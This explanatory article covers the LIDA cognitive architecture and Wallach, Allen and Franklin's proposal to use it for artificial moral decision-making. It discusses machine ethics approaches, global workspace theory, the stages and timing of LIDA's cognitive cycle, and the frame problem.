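# Global Workspace Architectures as Models of Artificial Moral Decision-Making: The LIDA Proposal

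## Machine ethics, global workspace theory and how they met

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) is a cognitive architecture, a general design for a mind that programmers can turn into software or a robot controller. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, developed it with his research group. Between about 2008 and 2011, Franklin worked with Wendell Wallach, of Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind at Indiana University, on the proposal that LIDA could be the basis of a machine that makes moral decisions. Their proposal joined machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that can take moral considerations into account, with global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988 to explain what consciousness does in the mind. The two lines of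 research had previously had little contact.

### What machine ethics wanted

People wanted machines to behave morally before machine ethics became a field. In the 1940s Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws, in order of priority: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself. Many of his stories are about what happens when the laws conflict or a robot lacks a fact it needs. Research gathered pace around 2000, under names including machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics.

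The motive for machine ethics was practical, as programs had started to make choices that no person reviewed, in situations their designers had not foreseen. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes how a petrol pump refused Allen's credit card after he drove from Texas to California. The card company's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious because it was almost 2,000 miles from home, with no purchases in between. The refusal mattered little, but the authors asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. In a 2010 interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen argued that most machines that make harmful decisions have no means of taking the harm into account.

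In 2000 Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser coined the term "artificial moral agent" for a machine that factors moral considerations into its choice of action. Calling a machine this does not imply that it can be blamed or has rights. Allen, Smit and Wallach wrote in *Artificial Morality* (2005) that the aim was to design agents that act "as if" they were moral agents. In 2006 the same three admitted that they disagreed about whether a computer could have a mind, but they thought the engineering could go ahead regardless.

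Wallach and Allen also distinguished two degrees of moral ability. In a machine with operational morality, the designers have foreseen the situations and fixed the acceptable responses. A machine with functional morality works in more open settings, so it has to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation itself and choose accordingly. The LIDA proposal aims at functional morality.

Very little of this existed at the time. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach described the field as mostly philosophical reflection with a few experiments. At a 2005 symposium on machine ethics held by AAAI, the main American society for AI research, contributors presented a program that learned how to weigh duties in cases of informed consent, a neural network that classified ethical cases, and plans for a utilitarian household robot called Utilibot. The field also had no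 agreed test of success. Allen, Varner and Zinser had suggested a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one action by a human and one by a machine. The machine fails if the judge picks it out more often than chance. The three acknowledged that behaving no worse than a human may be too low a standard.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

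Allen, Smit and Wallach divided the ways of building such a machine into two approaches and a mixture of the two. In a top-down approach, designers start from an explicit ethical theory or set of rules, such as utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative or Asimov's laws, and work out what a computer would need to apply it. This is attractive because people can inspect the machine's commitments and use its rules to explain its decisions afterwards.

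Ethical theories are hard for a machine to apply. A theory's rules may conflict, or it may recommend no action at all. Utilitarianism requires predicting an action's consequences, which have no natural end. Wallach, Franklin and Allen concluded in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* that every top-down theory they had reviewed runs into some version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts bear on a decision without checking all of them. A robot that must not harm people needs to know a great deal about human psychology and the effects of its actions, and it needs some way of telling when it knows enough.

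A bottom-up approach puts learning or experience first. The designers set up an environment in which an agent tries out courses of action and receives rewards for the praiseworthy ones, or in which many generations of simple agents compete and the cooperative ones survive. An ethical theory, if there is one, describes the task but leaves the mechanism open. These approaches are modelled on evolution, child development and Aristotle's view that people acquire virtue through practice. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, thought such methods promising but slow, and saw no clear way to define the goal towards which a moral agent should evolve. A year earlier, he, Allen and Smit had noted that bringing up children, the one developmental method with a long record, does not reliably produce moral adults.

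A hybrid uses both. In the 2010 interview, Allen argues for hybrids on the grounds that no agent has time to compute all the consequences of an action before it acts, even with perfect information, so a moral agent needs dispositions that make it react acceptably without calculation. But dispositions can be bad, so the agent also needs to check its reactions against principles, partly before acting but mostly afterwards, and adjust them for the next occasion. On this view, duties, consequences and dispositions all count in a decision, and none always takes priority. The view is appealing, but the engineer still has the hard task of specifying how the fast reactions and the slow principles interact within one system. LIDA was Wallach and Allen's first detailed answer to this problem.

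### Faculties beyond reasoning

Even a good hybrid of rules and learning might fall short, because much of what people use in moral situations is neither. Wallach and Allen called the missing capacities "supra-rational" faculties. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, gave the fullest list:

- emotions
- a theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel
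- sociability
- empathy
- an understanding of what symbols mean
- an embodied relationship with the environment
- consciousness

They added that the list might grow, and the 2010 paper had already included a sense of self.

How much an agent needs these faculties depends on its job. Wallach observed that a financial system can calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, whereas a service robot in a hospital or a home will need to read the emotions of the people around it. People also often work out what is appropriate from one another's reactions as they interact, so an agent that cannot follow those reactions lacks part of the evidence. A care robot would clearly benefit from recognising distress, but its use for consciousness is much less clear unless consciousness has a definite function in thinking, which is what global workspace theory seeks to describe.

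### Global workspace theory

In Baars's *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), the mind consists of many specialist processes, such as those that recognise a face, parse a sentence or steady the hand. They work in parallel and almost always unconsciously. Each is good at its own task and exchanges little information with the rest. This arrangement copes well with routine, but when something new comes up, no single specialist can handle it or identify which of the others could help.

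Baars's solution is the global workspace, an exchange that can hold only one coherent content at a time. Specialist processes form coalitions that compete for attention, and the system broadcasts the winning coalition's content to every process at once. Processes that can use the content respond, so the broadcast recruits helpers without the system having to identify them in advance. Baars holds that the winning content is what a person is conscious of at that moment. The sight of a predator would normally win, though a sudden loud noise might briefly displace it. Baars compared the workspace to a blackboard in a classroom and to a television station in a human community. In an interview with Ramsøy (2005), *Global Workspace Theory*, he traced the idea to speech-recognition programs of the 1970s, in which separate sources of knowledge cooperated by reading from and writing to a shared store.

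Much of the evidence for global workspace theory comes from comparing how the brain processes the same stimulus consciously and unconsciously. Stanislas Dehaene's group scanned people's brains while flashing words at them. When a second image followed so quickly that people could not report the word, the word activated mainly the visual cortex. When they could report it, it also activated wide areas of the parietal and frontal cortex. This fits the theory well, although the widespread activity could be a result of seeing the word consciously rather than its cause.

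The LIDA proposal relies on a functional sense of "conscious," which means making information available throughout a system, whether or not anything is felt. A program can do this with a broadcast. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state, and the dispute over it is a separate matter.

By 2010, research teams led by Dehaene, Murray Shanahan and Franklin had each built computer models of parts of the theory. Wallach and Allen chose Franklin's because it covered the most, including perception, several kinds of memory, feelings, learning and the choice of action. A model of the broadcast alone would have left out most of what a moral agent needs. They were careful not to claim that Franklin's was the only architecture that could support moral decision-making.

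### IDA, the Navy's job finder

Franklin's model began as IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), a program meant to automate completely the work of the US Navy's detailers. The Navy employed some 280 detailers to assign sailors to new posts at the end of each tour of duty. *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (Franklin, 2003) describes how IDA worked for one community of sailors, the aircraft technicians.

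The sailor sends an email asking for a new post, perhaps with a preferred location. IDA looks up the personnel record, searches the Navy's list of open jobs and draws up a short list. It then scores each job with a weighted sum:

fitness = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Each function f measures how well the job suits the sailor in one respect, such as moving costs or the policy that sea duty should follow shore duty, and each coefficient c sets how much that respect counts. IDA has to satisfy about sixty policies. It next checks whether the dates work out, allowing for leave, travel and training, and chooses a job to offer through an internal process of proposal and objection. It then writes to the sailor, who may refuse and ask for something else. A negotiation can run to half a dozen messages. If they don't reach an agreement, IDA assigns a job anyway, which the Navy wanted to happen rarely.

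In IDA, small programs called attention codelets watched for situations that called for attention, gathered the relevant information into coalitions and competed to have it broadcast through the global workspace to the rest of the system. Franklin called IDA a "conscious" software agent, always in quotation marks, and explained in *"Conscious" Software Agents* that the word meant IDA implements Baars's theory.

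IDA ran, and it could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders. But two years into the five-year project, the Navy shifted towards a system in which each of more than 300,000 sailors would have their own agent, so IDA never dealt with sailors who were actually seeking reassignment, although Wallach, Franklin and Allen later described it as a running agent that finds new posts for sailors. The tests used human detailers playing the part of sailors. Franklin's account of those tests describes typical exchanges but gives no figures on how IDA's choices compared with a detailer's. IDA is therefore good evidence that an architecture of this kind can carry out a complicated office job from start to finish, but weaker evidence that it does the job well.

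### From IDA to LIDA

The L in LIDA stands for learning, the main thing the new architecture added. D'Mello, Franklin, Baars and colleagues described three kinds in *A Cognitive Science Based Machine Learning Architecture* (2006). Perceptual learning covers new objects, categories and relations, episodic learning covers events, and procedural learning covers new actions and improvements to old ones. A fourth kind, learning what to attend to, was still only planned in 2010. Following Baars's argument that attention is enough for learning, LIDA can learn from every broadcast, and what it learns fades unless later experience reinforces it. Broadcasts are frequent because LIDA runs in cognitive cycles, which are rounds of sensing, attending and acting. Franklin's group thinks humans go through five to ten of these cycles a second.

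LIDA also differs from IDA in a way that matters for the moral proposal. IDA was a single program built for one job, whereas LIDA is a general design whose users must supply the sensors, possible actions and motivations for a particular setting. In 2010, parts of LIDA ran on a computer and other parts existed only as designs. The name has since changed to match the model's wider ambition. In *Embodied Intelligence* (2022), LIDA stands for Learning Intelligent Decision Agent and is meant to provide a unified theory of human, animal and artificial minds.

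### How the two lines met

Researchers in separate fields were already working on emotion, social skills and consciousness in machines, but none of those fields aimed at moral decisions. Wallach and Allen reasoned that a machine with general intelligence would need the same faculties for its other tasks. It therefore made sense to look for an existing model of general intelligence with places for these supra-rational faculties, and to ask how rules and learned dispositions would fit into it. Franklin had argued in 2003 that IDA showed what consciousness contributes to ordinary decisions, and the collaboration extended that argument to moral ones.

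Three main texts came out of it:

| Year | Text | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Chapter 11 of *Moral Machines*, the book by Wallach and Allen | Presents LIDA as a possible basis for an artificial moral agent |
| 2010 | The paper by Wallach, Franklin and Allen in *Topics in Cognitive Science* | Gives the first full account of how LIDA would make a moral decision |
| 2011 | The paper by Wallach, Allen and Franklin in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | Asks what consciousness contributes to moral decisions |

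The 2010 paper is the centre of the proposal. One of the two goals Wallach and colleagues stated in it was to outline a comprehensive account of moral decision-making. Philosophers and psychologists had tended to focus on a single mechanism, such as reasoning, moral sentiments, intuitions, rules of thumb or a moral grammar, and few had tried to show how the mechanisms work together. Someone building a moral agent from the ground up has to include all of them.

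Their second goal was to demonstrate the domain-general thesis, that many moral decisions can be made with the same cognitive machinery as other decisions. The thesis is easier to accept because they define moral decisions broadly. In the 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues count any choice as moral if consideration of its effects on others influences it, which includes quick, habitual acts as well as difficult dilemmas. By that standard, IDA was arguably already making simple moral decisions, since it had to cater to the sailor's wishes as well as the Navy's needs. Wallach and colleagues allowed that some classes of moral decision may need extra mechanisms, and left the design of these for later.

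The 2010 paper makes a weaker and a stronger claim, and moves between them with the phrase "in other words". The weaker claim is that general machinery *can* produce moral decisions, which a working design would be enough to establish. The stronger claim is that general processes *do* support human moral cognition. A design cannot settle this, because people might have a dedicated moral faculty even if a machine can manage without one. LIDA bears on the stronger claim only to the extent that it models the human mind accurately. Franklin's group believes it will prove more faithful than its rivals, but that is a hope about what future evidence will show.

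Wallach and his co-authors expected other objections. Neuroscientists might find LIDA too modular to resemble a brain. Moral philosophers might reply that an agent without Kantian autonomy is not engaged in moral reflection. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had argued that a moral decision requires an agent to feel the conflict between its own interests and the needs of others, a capacity that would be extremely hard to build. They did not try to refute these critics. They wrote that their agent might be neither a perfect utilitarian nor a perfect follower of duty, and was meant as "a practical solution to a practical problem", namely how to get a machine to consider as many of the morally important facts as it can before it has to act. They accepted that it was impossible to know whether a finished LIDA would have the moral acumen this calls for without building and testing one.

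## One LIDA cognitive cycle, step by step

A LIDA agent does everything through cognitive cycles of sensing, attending and acting. Longer tasks, such as planning a route or weighing a moral objection, take many cycles, which is why Franklin's group calls the cycle a cognitive "atom". If Wallach and his co-authors are right that many moral decisions need no special mechanisms, the cycle contains most of what those decisions require.

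*The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) describes a LIDA agent that watches a light that can be red or green and presses a button when it turns green. The table follows a green light through one cycle, listing the modules in roughly the order in which it reaches them, although most of them run all the time and do not wait for one another. The table draws on the 2010 paper and on *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2016), which gives the fullest description of the modules.

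| Module | What goes in | What comes out | What holds the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory memory | Raw data from the sensors | Simple features, such as a colour | Varies with the agent's sensors |
| Perceptual memory | Features, and cues from the situational model | The percept: whatever the agent has recognised | Nodes and links |
| Situational model | The percept, features and remembered events | The agent's current picture of its circumstances | Nodes and links |
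| Episodic memories | Cues from the situational model | Remembered events | Strings of ones and zeros |
| Structure-building codelets | Parts of the situational model, and recent broadcasts | New nodes and links | Small programs |
| Attention codelets | Parts of the situational model | Coalitions | Small programs |
| Global workspace | Coalitions | One broadcast | Coalitions, each with an activation |
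| Procedural memory | The broadcast | Possible actions, fitted to the situation | Action templates |
| Action selection | Possible actions | One chosen action | A network of possible actions |
| Sensory-motor memory | The chosen action and fresh sensory data | Motor commands | Templates for movements |

### Building a picture of the situation

When the light turns green, the change first reaches sensory memory, which in humans holds incoming data for tens of milliseconds. Feature detectors scan this data for simple properties. The button-pressing agent has only two detectors, one for red and one for green. The green detector responds and passes activation to the "green light" node in perceptual memory.

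Perceptual memory contains everything the agent can recognise. Its nodes stand for features, objects, categories, events, actions and feelings, and its links stand for relations such as causation or membership of a category. Activation spreads along the links. Each node has a base-level activation, which measures how useful it has been in the past, and a current activation, which measures how relevant it is now. Together they determine whether the agent recognises something:

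total activation = F(base-level activation, current activation)

A node enters the percept if its total activation exceeds a threshold. Franklin and colleagues describe total activation only as "some function" of the node's current and base-level activation. As long as it rises with both, an agent needs less sensory evidence to recognise something that has often been useful than to recognise something rare.

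The percept then enters the situational model. For the button-pressing agent, this is a single node. A more capable agent's model also includes material left over from earlier cycles, which fades within tens of seconds, and imagined or planned scenes, which carry a marker that distinguishes them from real ones.

Everything that enters the model automatically cues two memories for events. Transient episodic memory keeps events for a few hours or a day in humans, and lets a driver remember where the car is parked today. Declarative memory can keep them for a lifetime. Each returns events associated with the cue, which then act as new cues. A person waiting for the light might thus recall that it changed early last time. The button-pressing agent did not need episodic memory, so its designers left it out.

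Structure-building codelets add relationships that neither the senses nor memory supplied. One might link an object to a category, while another might identify an earlier event as the cause of a new one. A new structure's activation depends on the activation of the elements it combines, how well they match what the codelet searches for, and the codelet's base-level activation, which rises whenever something the codelet built appears in a broadcast. Codelets build many more structures than the agent can attend to, and most fade unused.

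### The workspace and the global workspace

The situational model is part of a module called the workspace, which is easy to confuse with the global workspace. The agent assembles its picture of the situation in the workspace, whose contents are preconscious, meaning that they are not yet conscious but could become so. Coalitions taken from that picture then compete in the global workspace, and only the winner's content becomes conscious.

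Baars's theory has only the global workspace, and writers often shorten this to "the workspace." Wallach and colleagues do so in their 2011 paper when they describe how the contents of "the workspace" reach processes throughout the nervous system. In LIDA's vocabulary that would be wrong, because most of the workspace's contents are never broadcast.

The preconscious workspace also contains the Conscious Contents Queue, a record of recent conscious contents. It covers the last few tens of broadcasts, or about three seconds in humans. Codelets use it to estimate how long an event lasted or what came before it.

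### Competing for the broadcast

In a busy environment, the situational model contains too much for the agent to act on at once. Attention codelets narrow it down, as they did in IDA. Each searches for one kind of content and puts what it finds into a coalition, which it can form jointly with other codelets. The moral proposal would add codelets that search for morally relevant content.

Franklin and colleagues describe at least four kinds of attention codelet. A default codelet picks up whatever is most active but can give it only a low activation. Others have specific, learned concerns. Expectation codelets search for the results of a recent action, and intention codelets search for anything that could help with the current goal.

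The strength of a coalition depends on four factors:

coalition's activation = G(activation of its contents, codelet's base-level activation, match between the contents and the codelet's concern, time since the last very strong winner)

A codelet gains base-level activation each time its coalition wins, which makes its later coalitions more likely to win. The fourth factor is included because a very strong winner puts all the attention codelets into a refractory period, during which they give new coalitions less activation. Madl and Franklin used a similar idea in 2012 to reproduce the attentional blink. People watching a rapid stream of characters for two targets usually miss the second if it comes soon after the first with another character in between. A LIDA agent whose attention took about 400 milliseconds to recover also missed the second target.

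The coalition with the highest activation wins. The competition does not run to a fixed schedule, and any of four conditions can start it:

- One coalition's activation passes a threshold.
- The combined activation of all the coalitions passes a separate threshold.
- No new coalition has arrived for a set time.
- No broadcast has occurred for a set time.

The last condition explains why something always comes to mind, even when nothing important is happening. The winning coalition can change from one cycle to the next. Wallach and colleagues (2011) give the example of a driver. The state of the road wins in many cycles, but once the driver has settled on a response, or found that none is needed, that coalition weakens and the radio can win for a few cycles.

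For the agent waiting at the traffic light, the global workspace contains only one coalition, which wins as soon as its activation passes the threshold. The workspace then broadcasts "green light" to almost every module, and the agent is conscious of the light in the functional sense. Apart from a separate alarm route for emergencies, content that loses the competition cannot prompt an action in that cycle. The competition is therefore crucial for moral decisions, because an agent may recognise that someone is in distress but not act on it if that content loses.

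### From broadcast to action

The broadcast matters most to procedural memory, which stores action templates that Franklin's group calls schemes. A template has a context, an action, an expected result and a base-level activation, which estimates how likely the action is to produce that result in that context. A template for the button-pressing task might combine the context "the light is green", the action "press" and the result "the button is down".

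If the broadcast sufficiently matches a template, the template produces a copy of itself with the details of the current situation filled in. The group calls this copy a behaviour. Its strength again depends on several factors:

behaviour's activation = H(activation of the broadcast content, template's base-level activation, overlap between the content and the template's context, closeness of the result to the agent's goals)

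In the 2010 paper, feelings in the broadcast also strengthen any template whose context includes them, and this is how LIDA is meant to represent motivation.

The behaviours then enter a network in the action selection module. Each one strengthens the behaviours it would make possible and those that would make it possible, and weakens any that would undo the conditions it needs. The module unconsciously chooses one behaviour that fits the circumstances and has enough activation. The group calls this consciously mediated action selection because the agent is conscious of the green light but not of deciding to press.

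Finally, sensory-motor memory turns the chosen behaviour into motor commands. It fills in details, such as how far to reach, using fresh data from sensory memory that bypasses the broadcast. Meanwhile, a new expectation codelet starts to watch for the result, which will reach the agent's senses in a later cycle.

The button-pressing agent shows that the code can carry an event from the senses to an action. It does not test the competitions, which are the most distinctive part of the design, because only one coalition ever reached the global workspace and only one action was possible in each state of the light.

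The functions F, G and H are also a weak point. Franklin and colleagues list the inputs to each but not how to combine them. The software has default settings that a programmer can change in configuration files, so an agent's behaviour depends heavily on tuning. Madl and colleagues accept this and propose a sensible test. They suggest looking for one set of values that reproduces many different experiments without adjustment, and revising the model if none can be found.

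LIDA also uses the word "activation" for several things: a node's usefulness, a codelet's record of success and the likelihood that an action will work. In *A Study in Activation*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) count LIDA's use of the concept among the most varied in any cognitive architecture. They also point out that researchers use the term so broadly that it is hard to discuss precisely.

### How long a cycle takes

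In 2010, Wallach and colleagues estimated that a human cycle lasts roughly 300 milliseconds. Five to ten cycles can occur each second only because they overlap. If a new cycle starts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and each lasts 300, an average of 1.5 to 3 are under way at once. Most of the processing can overlap, but broadcasts must happen one at a time, as must choices of action.

Madl and colleagues went through the neuroscience literature and estimated the length of each stage:

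| Stage | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Perception | 80–100 ms |
| Start of the conscious broadcast | 200–280 ms after the stimulus |
| Choice of action | 60–110 ms |
| Whole cycle | 260–390 ms |

The evidence for perception is the most direct. In one study, researchers used electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients to tell what category of object a patient was seeing as early as 100 milliseconds after it appeared. In others, magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the brain impaired vision most when delivered 80 to 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared, and had little effect later.

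The estimated timing of the broadcast comes mainly from comparing brain responses to stimuli that people noticed and stimuli they missed. The responses began to differ at 200 to 300 milliseconds in one experiment, and at about 240 and 270 milliseconds in others.

The estimate of how long it takes to choose an action is less reliable. Few experiments measure this time, so Madl and colleagues mostly calculated it by subtraction, sometimes combining results from different experiments. One subtraction gave a range of 20 to 90 milliseconds, and they discarded the 20 as an outlier.

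They call all of these figures working estimates. The experiments used very simple tasks that mostly required no memory, so a cycle that involves recall could take much longer. The evidence supports a rough timetable for noticing something and responding to it, but it does not show that all thinking consists of such cycles. Wallach, Franklin and Allen had written that the neuroscience was consistent with the cycle but not conclusive.

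The claim of ten cycles a second also has a problem. Madl and colleagues tie each conscious moment to a brain rhythm that repeats four to seven times a second. Each cycle has its own broadcast and broadcasts cannot overlap, so this would allow at most seven cycles a second. The 2016 tutorial loosens this connection, allowing slower and faster rhythms.

Two LIDA agents use this timing. The button-pressing agent took 283 milliseconds on average over 30 trials, against about 200 for human adults. Madl and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people preparing to press before the light changes, which LIDA cannot yet do. The result is not strong evidence for the timings, because they had set the agent's internal delays to fit the brain data, for instance by running the attention codelets every 200 milliseconds. They acknowledge that it does not prove the timings correct.

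The second agent addressed the objection that if each cycle has one conscious content, consciousness should come in separate frames, like a film. In 1968 the psychologist D. A. Allport tested a strict version of this idea. People watched a line jump upwards repeatedly through twelve positions and adjusted its speed until they saw no movement. If frames were completely separate, movement should disappear at two different speeds, one twice the other, and people would stop at different points depending on whether they were speeding the line up or slowing it down. They stopped at about the same point, with the line completing its sequence in 95.5 milliseconds on average when they sped it up and 81.4 when they slowed it down. The LIDA agent stopped at 96 milliseconds in both cases. It could do so because LIDA lets content persist from one broadcast into the next. The simulation shows that overlapping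 frames can explain Allport's result, but so can the theory that consciousness is continuous.

### What has been programmed

In April 2011, Madl and colleagues described LIDA's software framework as almost complete, but the team was still working on procedural memory and action selection and had not yet programmed sensory-motor memory. The button-pressing agent worked without sensory-motor memory because a simple mechanism pressed the button.

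Franklin and colleagues published a module-by-module list in 2016:

| Status in 2016 | Parts of LIDA |
|---|---|
| Fully programmed | Workspace, Conscious Contents Queue, both episodic memories, global workspace, procedural memory, action selection |
| Partly programmed | Sensory memory, perceptual memory, both kinds of codelet, sensory-motor memory, carrying out movements, learning |
| Partly programmed, but only in individual agents | Spatial memory, control of a robot body, moral decision-making |
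| Not programmed | Emotions, alarms, volitional decision-making |

By then the basic cycle worked, but much of what a moral agent would need was still missing. The lack of emotions is particularly serious, because in LIDA all motivation is supposed to come from feelings.

The framework is written in Java, and programmers adapt it to each new agent. Franklin's team, the Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG), offers version 1.2 beta for non-commercial use on a page called *LIDA Software Framework*. The group's *Mind According to LIDA* describes the framework as covering much of the model, but not yet all of it. The group has also worked on replacing nodes and links with long lists of numbers, because large node-and-link networks are slow to compare and do not combine well with modern neural networks. In March 2026, the newest papers on CCRG's list dated from 2023.

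### Soar, ACT-R and CLARION

LIDA has several older or better-known rivals. Soar (developed by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom) and ACT-R (developed by John Anderson) rely on if-then rules that apply when their conditions match the contents of a short-term store. Ron Sun's CLARION combines explicit rules with neural networks. LIDA's action templates resemble if-then rules, but they respond to the broadcast rather than directly to the agent's whole picture of the situation. Each cycle therefore has two competitions, one over what to attend to and one over what to do.

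Wallach and colleagues were reluctant to claim that LIDA was more general or more powerful than these rivals, but they thought it was unique in some ways. They argued that, among comprehensive architectures, only LIDA broadcasts the most important content to every module, uses feelings as its only source of motivation, and separates choices made in a single cycle from decisions that take many cycles. They also claimed that only LIDA had four human-like kinds of learning, although the fourth was still only planned. Soar and ACT-R were working programs by then, so this compared LIDA's full design with existing software.

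LIDA does not match human timing better than the others either. By Madl and colleagues' figures, ACT-R takes about 235 milliseconds from stimulus to response, including the movement, which LIDA's 260 to 390 milliseconds leaves out. Human reaction times are about 190 to 220 milliseconds for a simple response and 356 to 400 for a choice between two, so ACT-R, which has no global broadcast, comes about as close as LIDA does.

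## How the system is meant to notice what matters morally

Because a LIDA agent acts almost entirely on what wins the broadcast, it depends on its attention codelets to pick out the facts that matter morally, such as a patient's tears or a promise made last week. Finding the relevant facts is the frame problem, which Wallach and Allen thought had defeated the top-down approaches. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and Baars had proposed an answer in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005). They argued that a global workspace lets a mind find what is relevant without searching everything it knows, which would give LIDA an advantage if they are right.

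### From a problem in logic to a problem about relevance

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original frame problem in 1969, when they were trying to make programs reason about actions in formal logic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Shanahan explains it with two rules:

- After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

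Suppose a red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the rules for painting and moving imply only that it is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

A programmer can add rules, called frame axioms, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules.

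Logicians had more or less solved this problem by the end of the 1990s. Their solution assumes by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as someone moving the object into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express this default because new facts never cancel its conclusions, so researchers developed logics in which new facts can cancel old conclusions.

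Philosophers took the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of working out what is relevant. In 1984 Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch an object from a room containing a time bomb. The object and the bomb are both on a wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is on the wagon but fails to see that this matters. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. This robot proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it blows up while it is still listing the irrelevant ones in order to ignore them.

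Jerry Fodor called the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem", and argued that no boundary drawn in advance can contain everything that might bear on a decision. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, gives the example of someone wondering what to have for breakfast. Deforestation in Borneo is relevant because the margarine may contain unsustainable palm oil, but nothing about choosing breakfast brings this moral consideration to mind.

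One proposal is to tell the machine which facts matter in which context. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the machine would first have to recognise the context, and could only do so from features it had already picked out as relevant. Another proposal is to let the machine stop thinking after a while, since people overlook things too. Fodor replied that this leaves open which facts it should have considered by then.

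### Why ethical theories run into it

In 2010, Wallach and colleagues argued in a single sentence that every top-down theory runs into the frame problem because a machine must know so much to apply it. They included Asimov's laws, Kant's categorical imperative, utilitarianism, virtue theories, formal logics of obligation and the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties. The argument is easy to reconstruct for each theory.

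A utilitarian machine has to compare the consequences of its options. Suppose it has ten possible actions, and each later step has ten possible outcomes. If it looks five steps beyond the action, it has 10 × 10⁵, or a million, chains of events to evaluate, and each extra step multiplies that by ten. For each chain, it must also decide whose welfare to count and which effects on them are worth predicting.

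Kant's test seems to need much less computation, but the machine must state the principle it is acting on before it can check whether one could will that everyone act on it. "Taking a car that belongs to someone else" and "taking the nearest car to get an injured child to hospital" can describe the same act, and may get different verdicts. To choose between the descriptions, the machine has to know which facts are relevant.

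Rules and duties also require the machine to notice the relevant facts. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so the robot has to look for harms it did not cause and nobody has mentioned. Ross's duty of gratitude gives no guidance until the machine remembers that someone did it a favour.

A common shortcut in AI is to update only the data that an action directly concerns. A robot that takes a cup from the cupboard will then overlook a spoon lying in the cup, because its goal had nothing to do with spoons. Such oversights rarely matter, but the shortcut is a bigger problem in moral cases, because harm to bystanders is often a side effect of this kind.

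### Letting the relevant facts come forward

Shanahan and Baars first argue that Fodor exaggerated the difficulty. A large memory is not an obstacle in itself, because a program can find an item in a sorted store of n items in about log₂ n steps, or around 30 steps for a billion items. Dennett's robots are slow because they go through possibilities one at a time, a design Shanahan and Baars call absurd.

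In Shanahan and Baars's account, the specialists in a global workspace bring the relevant facts forward themselves, because each watches for one kind of thing. Fodor had assumed that a central reasoning process has to fetch those facts. Asked what an inkblot looks like, a centralised mind would have to try out a face, then a butterfly, and so on. Shanahan and Baars suppose instead that one specialist is always looking for elephant shapes. If the blot resembles an elephant, this specialist competes strongly and wins the broadcast. In the same way, a specialist that watched for objects attached to whatever the robot was about to move would have brought the bomb forward.

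A footnote describes one way to program this. Each specialist rates its own relevance to the current situation, and the one with the highest rating gets the workspace. Shanahan and Baars cite an agent that Franklin and Arthur Graesser had described in 1999 as a working implementation of a global workspace, so their argument was partly about LIDA's predecessors. Neither the 2010 nor the 2011 paper on moral decisions cites Shanahan and Baars's paper, although both cite a later one by Shanahan. Wallach and his co-authors never claimed that LIDA solves the frame problem.

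Shanahan and Baars's most detailed evidence concerns analogy, which Fodor considered the hardest case because the useful comparison can come from anywhere in memory. They looked at three programs that search a memory for cases resembling a new one. On an ordinary computer, the work done by one of them, ARCS, grows in the worst case as n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored cases and m is the size of the largest, so doubling the number of cases can quadruple the work. Another, MAC/FAC, compares the new case with every stored case at once, so with enough parallel hardware its search time depends on the size of the cases but not on how many there are.

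This is a gain, and it would help a moral agent recognise that a new dilemma is similar to an old one. But as Shanahan and Baars acknowledge, other kinds of parallel computing would suit MAC/FAC just as well as a workspace would. They rely more on the third program, LISA, which searches memory in parallel but compares cases piece by piece in a small short-term store, much as conscious thought seems to. This resemblance between LISA and a global workspace is weak support for their conclusion that the frame problem has been "dissolved".

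### What the specialists must already know

The main objection is that the proposal only moves the problem of deciding what is relevant. *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, argues that the mind now needs an unlimited number of specialists instead of unlimited time. If there is one for every fact that might matter, many will be active all the time, and the specialist for bombs on wagons will have to compete with one that has detected something about the number of walls. If the designers include only the relevant specialists, or the workspace accepts only relevant signals, something must already have determined what is relevant.

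Lloyd Rice, a reader of the blog, replied that a mind needs specialists only for what it has experienced, which might mean several thousand rather than millions. This is a fair answer for an agent with long and varied experience, but it is less reassuring for a new machine or for anyone in an unfamiliar situation.

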